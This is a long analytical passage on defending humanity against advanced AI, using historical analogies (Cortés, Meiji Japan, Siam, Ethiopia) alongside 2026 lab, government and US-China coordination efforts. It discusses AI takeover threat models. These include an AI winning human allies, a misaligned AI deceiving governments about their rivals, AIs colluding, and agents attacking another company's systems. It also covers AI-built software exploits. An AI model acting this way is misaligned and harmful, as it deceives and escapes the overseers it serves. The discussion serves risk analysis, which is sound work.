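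An AI could similarly gain human allies by offering one group an advantage over another. This could work even if the AI were weaker than humanity as a whole and honest about the immediate help it offered, as long as the group feared its rivals more than the AI. Planning, diplomacy and armies would not protect humans who used them mainly against each other, as Tlaxcala and the Aztecs did.

The conquistadors were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so their success shows that newcomers can win without a large gap in intelligence, at least when they also have better weapons, reinforcements and an epidemic on their side. It doesn't show what such a gap would do, or that every newcomer could find willing partners. Tlaxcala had an enemy on every border, and a government with less to fear from its neighbours would have less reason to accept an alliance with newcomers.

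People today also know how these alliances ended, which the lords of Tlaxcala could not have known. They can consider what an AI offering help might do once it no longer needed them, and refuse the offer if the likely outcome is bad. But a group may still be tempted to accept if it expects its rivals to do so.

Spain still wanted labour, tribute, soldiers and converts from the survivors, so its treatment of them is a poor guide to what an AI that needed nothing from people would do. An AI's human allies would have the most leverage at the beginning, as Tlaxcala did in 1520, when Cortés had nowhere else to retreat.

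## Rival states and firms as an obstacle to joint defence against AI

The companies and governments developing AI are rivals, much as Tlaxcala and the Aztecs were when Cortés arrived. In 2026 many people at these companies warned that AI was advancing too fast and that no company could realistically slow down alone. Slowing down together would be easier in an assurance game, where each developer would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, than in a collective-action problem, where each would race ahead even if it knew the others had slowed down.

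### Which game the developers are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual diagnosis that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. This description fits an assurance game as well as it fits a prisoner's dilemma.

Which game a lab is in may depend on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose two labs each choose between racing and pacing, which means slowing down enough for safety work to keep up. If either lab races, a disaster ruins both with probability *d*. The table gives one lab's average payoff.

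| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab paces** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 4 × (1 − *d*) | 2 × (1 − *d*) |

If *d* is 10 percent, racing is worth 3.6 against a rival that paces and 1.8 against one that races, so the lab races either way. If *d* is 50 percent, racing against a rival that paces is worth only 2, and the lab would rather pace. It will pace if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to pace. The collective-action problem becomes an assurance game when *d* passes 25 percent, but cooperation is still fragile just above that point. At 30 percent, the lab will pace only if it thinks its rival is more than 87.5 percent likely to do the same.

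These numbers are invented, and the payoff of 0 makes losing the race no better than a disaster. A lab that preferred second place to a disaster would need less trust in its rival before agreeing to slow down. The example may help explain why calls for coordination grew louder after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026. It also suggests that coordination requires both labs to fear a disaster, since a lab that puts the risk at 10 percent will race even if its rival is terrified and ready to slow down.

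A government might also prefer racing to joint restraint, because it expects to win or thinks it would lose too much from a slowdown. If pacing together were worth only 1.5 to it, and *d* were 10 percent, it would rather have both sides race. Trust and inspections wouldn't help then, because the government wouldn't want the agreement.

### What the companies promised

In February 2026 Anthropic behaved like a firm that didn't trust its competitors to pause development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, had included a pledge to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped this pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. If the two leading companies were level and both followed this rule, neither would pause. The policy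 also binds only Anthropic, which can change it.

By June Anthropic had called explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and Axios reports that it was the first leading lab to do so. On 28 July employees of several labs published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow AI down alone.

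According to Fortune (2026), the letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the letter asks for preparation for future coordination, not for a slowdown now. It contains no binding commitments and nothing that others could verify.

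The statement is some evidence of an assurance game, since people at rival labs publicly told each other that they would like to slow down together. But most of the signatories don't set their employers' strategy, and a lab that planned to race would also gain by encouraging others to slow down. Barrett and Dannenberg's students used their proposals in much the same way.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and proposed three steps:

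1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like that of an employee. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

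Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second is harder because some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, as Amodei acknowledges. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said the subject had dominated recent discussions at his company. He also promised to adopt the evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger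 Amodei had in mind, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and outsiders would know less about the lab's progress.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that same month that no industry-wide slowdown was needed. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can sensibly hold back a faulty product on its own, but that doesn't show that it could sustain a long delay while its rivals kept going.

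OpenAI's promise is probably the best evidence that the companies are in an assurance game, because OpenAI matched a rival's move when nothing compelled it to. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than slowing down research, so the promise doesn't show that either company would slow down if the other did. Evaluators could still help find out by giving each company good reason to believe the other. They can't punish a company that breaks its word, however, so their reports won't be enough if the companies are really in a collective-action problem.

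A law could impose penalties and, unlike a promise among worried companies, would bind a lab that thought the danger was small. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

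Anthropic's strategy may make restraint harder. Amodei argues that a company near the front can start a "race to the top", in which its rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one to adopt better practices and one to build superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

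### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and hacking, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an independent outside auditor, and appoints an independent board committee to read the reports.

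The accord is a weak answer to either game. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no legal force, imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and doesn't name the auditors. It also sets no limit on speed, so a company could comply fully and still race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The heads of some important companies, including Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

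The signatories met administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors might start a month before there are any common standards to audit against. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January too.

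The accord leaves open whether these steps could become law. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may influence that decision. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February.

### The United States and China

Three days before the accord, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump responded to calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins". If he meant this literally, he would rather run a race he expects to win than accept any joint restraint.

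The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile too. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and argues that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. If China accepted these terms, it would be agreeing to stay behind as well as to slow down.

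The two governments have made more progress on accidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a dialogue, and the White House expected the two sides to meet for it by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

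Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* says that Trump acknowledged some negative aspects of the technology that needed care, and that the two governments still had to settle the details of the warning channel.

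The clearest result concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he spoke only of "major" operations, so it isn't clear how much the understanding covers. It would also be hard to verify, since a rival can't easily tell whether a person or a program ordered an attack. The warning channel has a similar problem because it depends on each government volunteering that its own AI has gone wrong, which could be embarrassing and might reveal a weakness.

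On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told his interviewer that the agreement on weapons had nothing to do with competition, which may be why the two governments could reach it. Each can gain from cooperating on accidents and autonomous weapons without giving up its chance to win. That isn't true of cooperating on the speed of development, and they have made no comparable promises about it.

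### Striking first at a rival's AI programme

In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks while it still can. A government that expects a rival to gain a lasting lead in AI is in the same position. A country that built superintelligence first might outgrow the rest of the world or find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons. It could promise beforehand to share the benefits, but nobody could enforce the promise afterwards.

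Suppose two states are competing for something that yields 1 unit a year, and each values a year's yield at nine-tenths of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. A state that strikes its rival's AI programme now has an even chance of keeping all of it, so striking is worth 5 minus the state's losses from the fighting. If the state waits, the most its rival can offer is this year's unit, because the rival will soon be strong enough to take the rest. Striking is therefore better if those losses are less than 4.

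Suppose a state values the result of an attack at about 4 units. It would lose 1 unit by carrying out a cyberattack, but 20 if the cyberattack led to nuclear war. The state would gain on average by attacking if it thinks the chance of escalation is below about 16 percent. Nuclear weapons can therefore deter an open invasion but still leave a state willing to risk sabotage.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing data centres. They think this threat could bring stability, because a state that expected sabotage might not make the bid. They call the arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual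 assured destruction.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued the same year that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, partly because deterrence needs a line both sides can see. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not what software it runs, and a lab may keep its best models secret. So a government could strike at a harmless project or wait too long to strike at a dangerous one. Sabotage might also delay a rival only briefly if it had copies of the model elsewhere.

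The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that states would attack a rival to stop it from building superintelligence first. The United States alone had the bomb until 1949, and some Americans urged an attack on the Soviet Union before it could catch up, but no president ordered one. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it responded by putting more effort into a secret programme. Leaders seem reluctant to start a war to prevent a danger that may never come, and it is very uncertain whether the first superintelligence would bring a lasting lead. A government that became sure the lead would last might behave differently.

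Amodei's wish to coordinate with China while keeping export controls has a drawback. A wide American lead would let American labs slow down without falling behind, but it would also give China more reason to fear what they did next. Greater openness would reassure a government that had overestimated its rival's progress but alarm one that had underestimated it. A country could make its promises more believable by building an AI that refused to help it subjugate others, but only if its rivals could check how it had trained the AI.

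### How rivalry could help a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI would be harder to stop if each of two rivals saw its own AI as its best protection against the other. Governments already reason a little like this. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He may be right about current models, but a government that thought this way would find it very hard to switch off an AI it had begun to doubt, because it would lose its defence while its rival kept one.

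For example, suppose each of two governments thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its own AI is misaligned, and that leaving a misaligned AI running would do it 100 units of harm. Leaving the AI on then does 20 units of harm on average. Suppose also that switching it off alone would leave the country exposed and do 30 units of harm. If each government expects the other to leave its AI on, both leave them on, although each would avoid 20 units of harm if they switched off together. This is an assurance game as long as neither would gain more than 20 units from being the only one with an AI. If that would bring no gain, each should switch off if it is more than one-third sure that the other will. If it would bring a gain of 10 units, each has to be more than half sure.

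The AI could try to influence those judgements, for example by exaggerating the rival's strength or casting doubt on reports that the rival was ready to stop, while giving excellent help with everything else. Tlaxcala's lords could at least see Cortés's soldiers for themselves, but a government that relied on AI to analyse its intelligence might have no independent way to check what it was told about its rival.

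Companies face a smaller version of this problem. Axios reports that Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code by June. A lab that suspected such a model and stopped using it would probably fall behind a lab that ignored the same suspicion. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

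### The case for many centres of power

Rivalry also has advantages. If a single project built the only superintelligence, one error in training, one theft or one corrupt leader could decide everyone's future. Separate projects avoid this single point of failure, much as the Mapuche had no central ruler for the Spaniards to seize. Rivals also have good reason to look for faults in each other's systems. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

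Whether several AIs are safer than one depends on whether the aligned ones can contain a misaligned one. Suppose five AIs of similar strength each have an independent 10 percent chance of being misaligned. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, while the chance that a majority are misaligned is below 1 percent. If an aligned majority can contain the rest, five AIs are much safer than one. If a single misaligned AI can do irreparable damage, for instance by releasing an engineered virus, five are about four times as dangerous as one.

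The independence assumption is also doubtful. Labs use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so their models may share flaws. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If the five AIs shared all their flaws, there would be a 10 percent chance that all of them were misaligned, leaving no aligned AI to check the others.

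AIs might also make deals with each other at people's expense. The agents in the Hugging Face attack acted, in Amodei's words, as a "fanatically devoted collective". They all came from one company, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how rivals' AIs would act. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that people can make collusion much harder by using AIs that differ in knowledge and purpose. But AIs that refuse to collude may fight instead, which could devastate human society even if neither side gains the upper hand.

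Alberto thinks two American companies dominate frontier AI and that the others will struggle to catch up. If so, an agreement to slow down would need trust between fewer parties, but fewer independent AIs would be available to contain a bad one. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. If they succeed, power would be spread more widely and it would be much harder for any agreement to cover everyone.

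However, AI projects can slow down together without merging. Countries that joined the ozone treaty kept their own chemical companies, and labs could accept a common limit on the pace of development while continuing to compete and criticise each other. They would still need someone to check compliance, and if they all relied on the same evaluators, a mistake by those evaluators could affect every lab at once.

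## How Japan, Siam and Ethiopia armed themselves against stronger powers

People who can't agree to slow AI down could still try to build defences that keep up with it. In the nineteenth century, several non-European states tried to stay independent of European empires by adopting their weapons, administration and law, a strategy called defensive modernization. Ralston's *Importing the European Army* follows five countries, including Egypt, China and Japan, that remade their armies along European lines. He argues that copying the armies was the main reason these countries also copied European government and economic life. A standing army needs regular taxes, officials to collect them, and schools for its officers.

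Most states under this kind of pressure did not survive. Rorotoko's *Before Colonization* (2025) reports that the world had more states in 1825 than it has today, and that European colonialism then destroyed many of them. *Unconquered states* (Chehabi and Motadel, 2024) names China, Ethiopia, Japan, the Ottoman Empire, Persia and Siam as countries that held off European imperialism. These were exceptions, and the failures are at least as informative.

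### Japan

For more than two centuries Japan's military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, had kept out nearly all Westerners. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near the capital with four warships and a letter asking for open ports. He came back the next year with a larger squadron, and Japan opened two ports. In 1858 Japan signed treaties with the United States and four European powers that limited the tariffs it could charge. Under the treaties, foreigners accused of crimes in Japan would be tried by their own consuls instead of Japanese judges.

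Satsuma and Choshu, two of the semi-independent domains that made up Japan, tried to fight the Western powers. British ships bombarded Satsuma's main city in 1863, and a fleet from four Western countries destroyed Choshu's coastal guns a year later. Both domains responded by buying Western rifles and ships. In 1868 they led the coalition that overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name, an event known as the Meiji Restoration.

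The new government abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription and a national land tax in 1873. French and later German officers trained its army, and British officers trained its navy. In 1877 the conscripts, many of them peasants, put down a rebellion by samurai from Satsuma. A criminal code modelled on French law took effect in 1882, and a civil code modelled largely on German law in 1898. Western governments had defended their consular courts by saying that Japanese law was unfit for Europeans, and the new codes made that claim hard to maintain. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its jurisdiction, other powers followed, and the foreign courts closed in 1899, 46 years after Perry's arrival.

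The textbook chapter *Japan and the World* credits Japan's change to its economic growth, its openness to trade and its embrace of Western ways. Japan was also lucky that in the 1850s and 1860s Britain and France were fighting in the Crimea and China, Britain faced a revolt in India, and the United States had a civil war.

Japan, which had feared being colonised by the West, then colonised its own neighbours. It took Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. According to *The Counter-Examples*, another textbook chapter, Japan's new leaders saw weaker neighbours as natural territory to absorb, as European states had after they industrialised.

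### Siam

King Mongkut of Siam (now Thailand) made concessions before anyone attacked him. In the Bowring Treaty of 1855, he agreed to cap import duties at 3 percent and exempt British subjects from Siamese courts. Hopper, in *Why Thailand was never colonized*, contrasts this with neighbouring Burma, which had fought Britain and already lost four provinces. Burma's king later built telegraph lines and modern schools, but Britain annexed the rest of his country in 1885. Hopper thinks the reforms came too late because Britain was by then committed to conquest.

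Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn took full control in 1873. He replaced a loose network of local lords with a central bureaucracy, created a standing army with German advisers, mapped the borders and gradually abolished slavery. To rebuild the legal system, he hired Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, a Belgian who knew European law but came from neither of the empires threatening Siam.

None of this stopped the French navy. In July 1893 French warships came up the river towards Bangkok. Siamese forts fired on them, but the ships broke through. France demanded the land east of the Mekong, most of it in today's Laos, and Siam handed it over along with 3 million francs. Three years later Britain and France agreed to leave the river basin around Bangkok alone, but they kept taking land outside it. According to Country Studies, Siam gave two provinces to French-occupied Cambodia in 1907. In 1909 it gave up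 its claims to four Malay states in exchange for a large railway loan and jurisdiction over British subjects. By Hopper's estimate, Siam ceded about 40 percent of its territory between 1893 and 1909.

Historians disagree about why the rest survived. *Survival through Reforms* (Haggard and Kang, 2025) argues that Siam's location gave it time and that its reforms removed the pretext for colonising it. *Resilient Statehood*, a 2026 book, as presented in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*, rejects geography as an explanation for the survival of Siam and seven other states and credits diplomacy, concessions, social cohesion and reform. *Military Reform in Siam* (Charney, 2024) argues that the decisive element was a military strong enough to run the country. But the army took power only in the 1930s, long after the French threat had peaked, and Siam's defences had failed in 1893.

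Rivalry between Britain and France seems the best explanation for why they stopped short of Bangkok. Each wanted to keep the other out, so an independent Siam between them suited both. Siam's reforms probably helped by giving the two empires a government that could keep order and honour a treaty. Le Minh Khai's *The Empire of Siam* says that many scholars call Siam a "semi-colony" because many foreigners there remained outside its law.

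### Ethiopia

In May 1889 Emperor Menelik II signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Italy, which had a colony on the Red Sea coast. The Amharic text allowed Menelik to use Italy as a go-between with other governments, while the Italian text required him to. Italy told the other powers that Ethiopia was its protectorate. Menelik protested, and in 1893 he renounced the treaty.

Menelik had been collecting weapons for years, paying for them by trading goods such as ivory, gold and coffee. French and Russian suppliers sold or gave him rifles, and so did Italy, which had hoped to make him a dependable client. Regional lords who had often fought the throne brought their men to join him, which Italy had not expected. On 1 March 1896 his army of about 100,000, mostly armed with rifles, met some 17,000 Italian-led troops at Adwa and killed about 6,000 of them. In October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.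 Chickering, Showalter and van de Ven (2012), in *The non-western world responds to imperialism, 1850–1914*, name Ethiopia as one of a few states whose new armies could resist powerfully, and judge most attempts to build such armies partly successful at best.

Italy invaded again in October 1935, this time with tanks, mustard gas and several hundred aircraft. Ethiopia had about a dozen aircraft and no industry that could make more. The League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy but left out oil, partly because Britain and France wanted Benito Mussolini, Italy's dictator, on their side against Hitler. The Italians took Addis Ababa in May 1936 and held the country for five years.

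Some Ethiopian reformers had wanted to follow Japan. *Survey of Ethiopia's Survival* (2023) quotes the historian Bahru Zewde, who thought this unrealistic because the social and technological gap between the countries was too wide. The *Survey* objects that such critics misunderstand Japan, which modernised to counter colonial threats and never wanted to become Western. But wanting to counter threats does not give a country the industry to build aircraft. Menelik had bought excellent weapons for 1896, but Ethiopia had not learned to make its own, as Japan had, so it fell behind as soon as weapons improved and sellers stopped supplying it.

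### States that reformed and lost

China began what it called self-strengthening after the First Opium War and the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that ended in 1864. Chickering and his co-authors describe a programme that included better tax collection, arsenals, shipyards and training as well as the purchase of British rifles. In 1884 a French squadron destroyed a Chinese fleet at Fuzhou in under an hour, beside a shipyard that French engineers had helped to build. China's northern fleet gave almost no help, and when Japan attacked it ten years later, the southern fleets stayed away. The northern fleet lost, even though it had two German-built battleships larger than any ship Japan had. China never became a colony, but it gave up Taiwan, several ports and much of its control over trade.

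Egypt began its reforms earlier, under Muhammad Ali, who governed it for the Ottoman sultan from 1805. He conscripted peasants, hired French officers and built factories. His army beat the sultan's so badly in the 1830s that Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia intervened together, and a settlement in 1841 limited his army to 18,000 men. His successors borrowed heavily from Europeans and ran out of money in 1876. Britain and France then took charge of Egypt's finances, an army officer led a revolt against foreign control, and Britain occupied the country in 1882. Egypt also had a weak legal position. *In the Shadow of Empire* describes how Ottoman provinces like Egypt acquired many features of a state without becoming independent.

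In Madagascar the Merina kingdom had British army instructors from around 1820, a cannon foundry run by a Frenchman and, later, written law codes and conscription. It tried to use Britain against France, but in 1890 Britain recognised a French protectorate over Madagascar, and France in return recognised a British one over Zanzibar. A French army landed in 1895 and lost more than 4,000 men to disease but only about 25 in combat. France annexed the island the next year.

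The Mapuche of southern Chile copied the Spaniards' use of cavalry without having a state. Lautaro, who led the attack that killed the Spanish governor in 1553, had been the governor's groom and knew his horses. Within a few decades the Mapuche had their own cavalry, and by 1604 they had driven the Spaniards from every town south of the Biobío River. Horses suited them because a few captured animals could breed into a herd. The Chilean army later came with repeating rifles, railways and the telegraph, which the Mapuche could not make, and Chile completed its conquest in 1883.

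### What the survivors had in common

Five conditions recur in the successes: decades of warning, weapons the defender could buy or copy, rival great powers to play off against each other, a state that held together, and an attacker with limited aims. The ratings in this table are debatable, and it is easy to find a neat pattern when we already know who won.

| Defender | Decades of warning | Weapons to buy or copy | Rivals to play off | Held together | Attacker had limited aims | Result |
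|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, after civil war | Mostly | Independent |
| Siam | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Kept its core |
| Ethiopia, 1896 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Won |
| Ethiopia, 1936 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Conquered |
| China | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly | Lost wars and land |
| Egypt | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Occupied |
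| Madagascar | Yes | Partly | Not after 1890 | Partly | No | Annexed |
| Mapuche | Yes | Horses only | Rarely | No central state | Until the 1860s | Conquered in 1883 |

Every defender in the table had decades of warning, so warning can't explain who survived, though it may still be necessary for survival. Atahualpa had almost none, and the Inca could not have built an arsenal between Pizarro's landing and the meeting at Cajamarca.

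Good weapons weren't enough either, as China's battleships showed. The ability to replace and improve weapons without the attacker's permission mattered more. Japan had this ability by the early twentieth century, but Ethiopia didn't have it in 1935.

Rivalry among the stronger powers best distinguishes the states that kept their independence from those that lost it. Siam and Menelik's Ethiopia faced powers that were competing with each other, while Madagascar and the Ethiopia of 1935 lost when their potential protectors decided they had more to gain from the invader. A defender has little control over such decisions. Madagascar's diplomats, for example, could not have offered Britain anything as valuable as France's recognition of its claim to Zanzibar.

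A united state helped Japan raise taxes and helped Menelik raise an army in Ethiopia, while China's fleets failed to fight together because China lacked one. The Mapuche are an exception, because having no central ruler helped them resist conquest. When the Spaniards defeated them in one valley, they could fight on in the next. But they could not have built a rifle factory while so decentralised.

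An attacker's aims depend partly on how much it expects to lose in pursuing them. In Fearon's terms, a defender gets a better deal by increasing the losses the attacker would suffer in a war. Italy gave up its claim to Ethiopia after Adwa because the colony no longer seemed worth the fighting, and France might have done the same in Madagascar if its losses had turned voters against the war. By 1935 Mussolini wanted an empire and revenge for Adwa, and he was willing to accept far greater losses. Concessions are riskier than resistance in this respect because they reduce the attacker's losses. Siam's concessions worked because Britain and France had agreed on where to stop.

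### Which conditions could hold against AI

Researchers discussed the danger of AI decades before anyone could build such a system. But people have had much less time to study the systems they may need to defend against, and AI could advance fast enough to make a defence obsolete before people finish it.

People might be able to play rival AIs or their developers against each other. This would protect people as it protected Siam only if each AI preferred leaving humans independent to letting its rival gain. But two AIs could also trade, as Britain and France did in 1890. One could leave the people in some region to the other in exchange for something it valued more.

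Humanity as a whole is more like China's fleets than Menelik's coalition. The Mapuche example suggests that scattered defenders can still be hard to conquer. People could apply this by keeping power grids, laboratories and communications separate enough that no single break-in gives control of all of them. That would give people more time, but it would not make them as strong as the AI.

Siam kept its core territory by giving up the rest. An AI with limited aims might accept a similar bargain from people, but one with unlimited goals could use each concession to enforce its next demand. Siam's reforms also worked partly by removing excuses that European governments needed to satisfy voters and each other, whereas an AI that answered to nobody would need no excuse.

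### How quickly others copy the leading AI

Copying is the condition that researchers can measure. The closest thing to Menelik's rifle market is the supply of downloadable open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. When they required the open model to outscore the closed model it was catching up with, the lag grew to six months.

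Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their makers tune them to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares the two kinds of test and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also don't always release their best models.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports tests of two Chinese models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. In one of the longer tests, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a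 closed model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek did worse. AISI puts open models' overall lag behind closed ones at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The narrowing may not have lasted. AISI cautioned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a newer open model. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months. The researchers used different tests, so the figures don't form a trend.

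A lag of a few months is very short next to Japan's 46 years, but its effect depends on how fast the leader improves. Suppose the leader's strength doubles every four months. A follower four months behind then has half the leader's strength, one six months behind has about 35 percent, and one eight months behind has a quarter. If the doubling speeds up to every two months and the lag stays at four, the follower drops from half to a quarter. A half or even a third might be enough for a defender with other advantages, such as Menelik's numbers. It would not be enough if the leader could win before any copy arrived.

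The measurements also come from a market where companies sell access to their best models and publish some of their methods. Menelik could arm himself partly because Italy sold him rifles. A misaligned AI that planned to fight would have no reason to sell anything useful, and it might keep its latest improvements secret. The lag is therefore better evidence of how evenly AI power will be spread among people and companies before a conflict than of how fast people could catch up during one.

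### Using AI to find and repair software faults

An attacker usually breaks into a computer through a fault in its software. AI can now find such faults in bulk, which helps defenders who find and repair them first. By May 2026, about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to harden important software, had used the unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 faults, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*.

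Repair is the bottleneck, as that article's title says. A repair can also help attackers, who can find the fault by comparing the old code with the new. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes tests of this on faults disclosed too recently for the models to have learned about them in training. Mythos produced its first demonstration attack on the core of Windows within 31 minutes. It crashed the system using 18 of 21 Windows faults and built eight full attacks, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. Working from 18 repairs to the Firefox browser, it built eight attacks that could run an intruder's code. Organisations often have to test a repair and shut systems down to install it, so they may stay exposed for much longer than it takes to build an attack.

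Openly available models can do this too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixed code but had not yet sent it to users, so they could not have installed it in time.

Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use AI agents to find and repair faults in running software without waiting for the vendor. This would shorten the time the software is exposed to attack, though a hurried repair to someone else's program could also break it.

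Even a good defence may leave gaps for a stronger attacker. Suppose a program has 100 serious faults and defenders find and repair 90 of them. An attacker that can find 95 percent of the remaining 10 still has nine or ten ways in, and it may need only one. If defenders repaired 99.9 percent instead, the chance that any fault remained would be about 10 percent. Thoroughness therefore matters more than keeping pace on average, and software makers keep introducing new faults as they add code.

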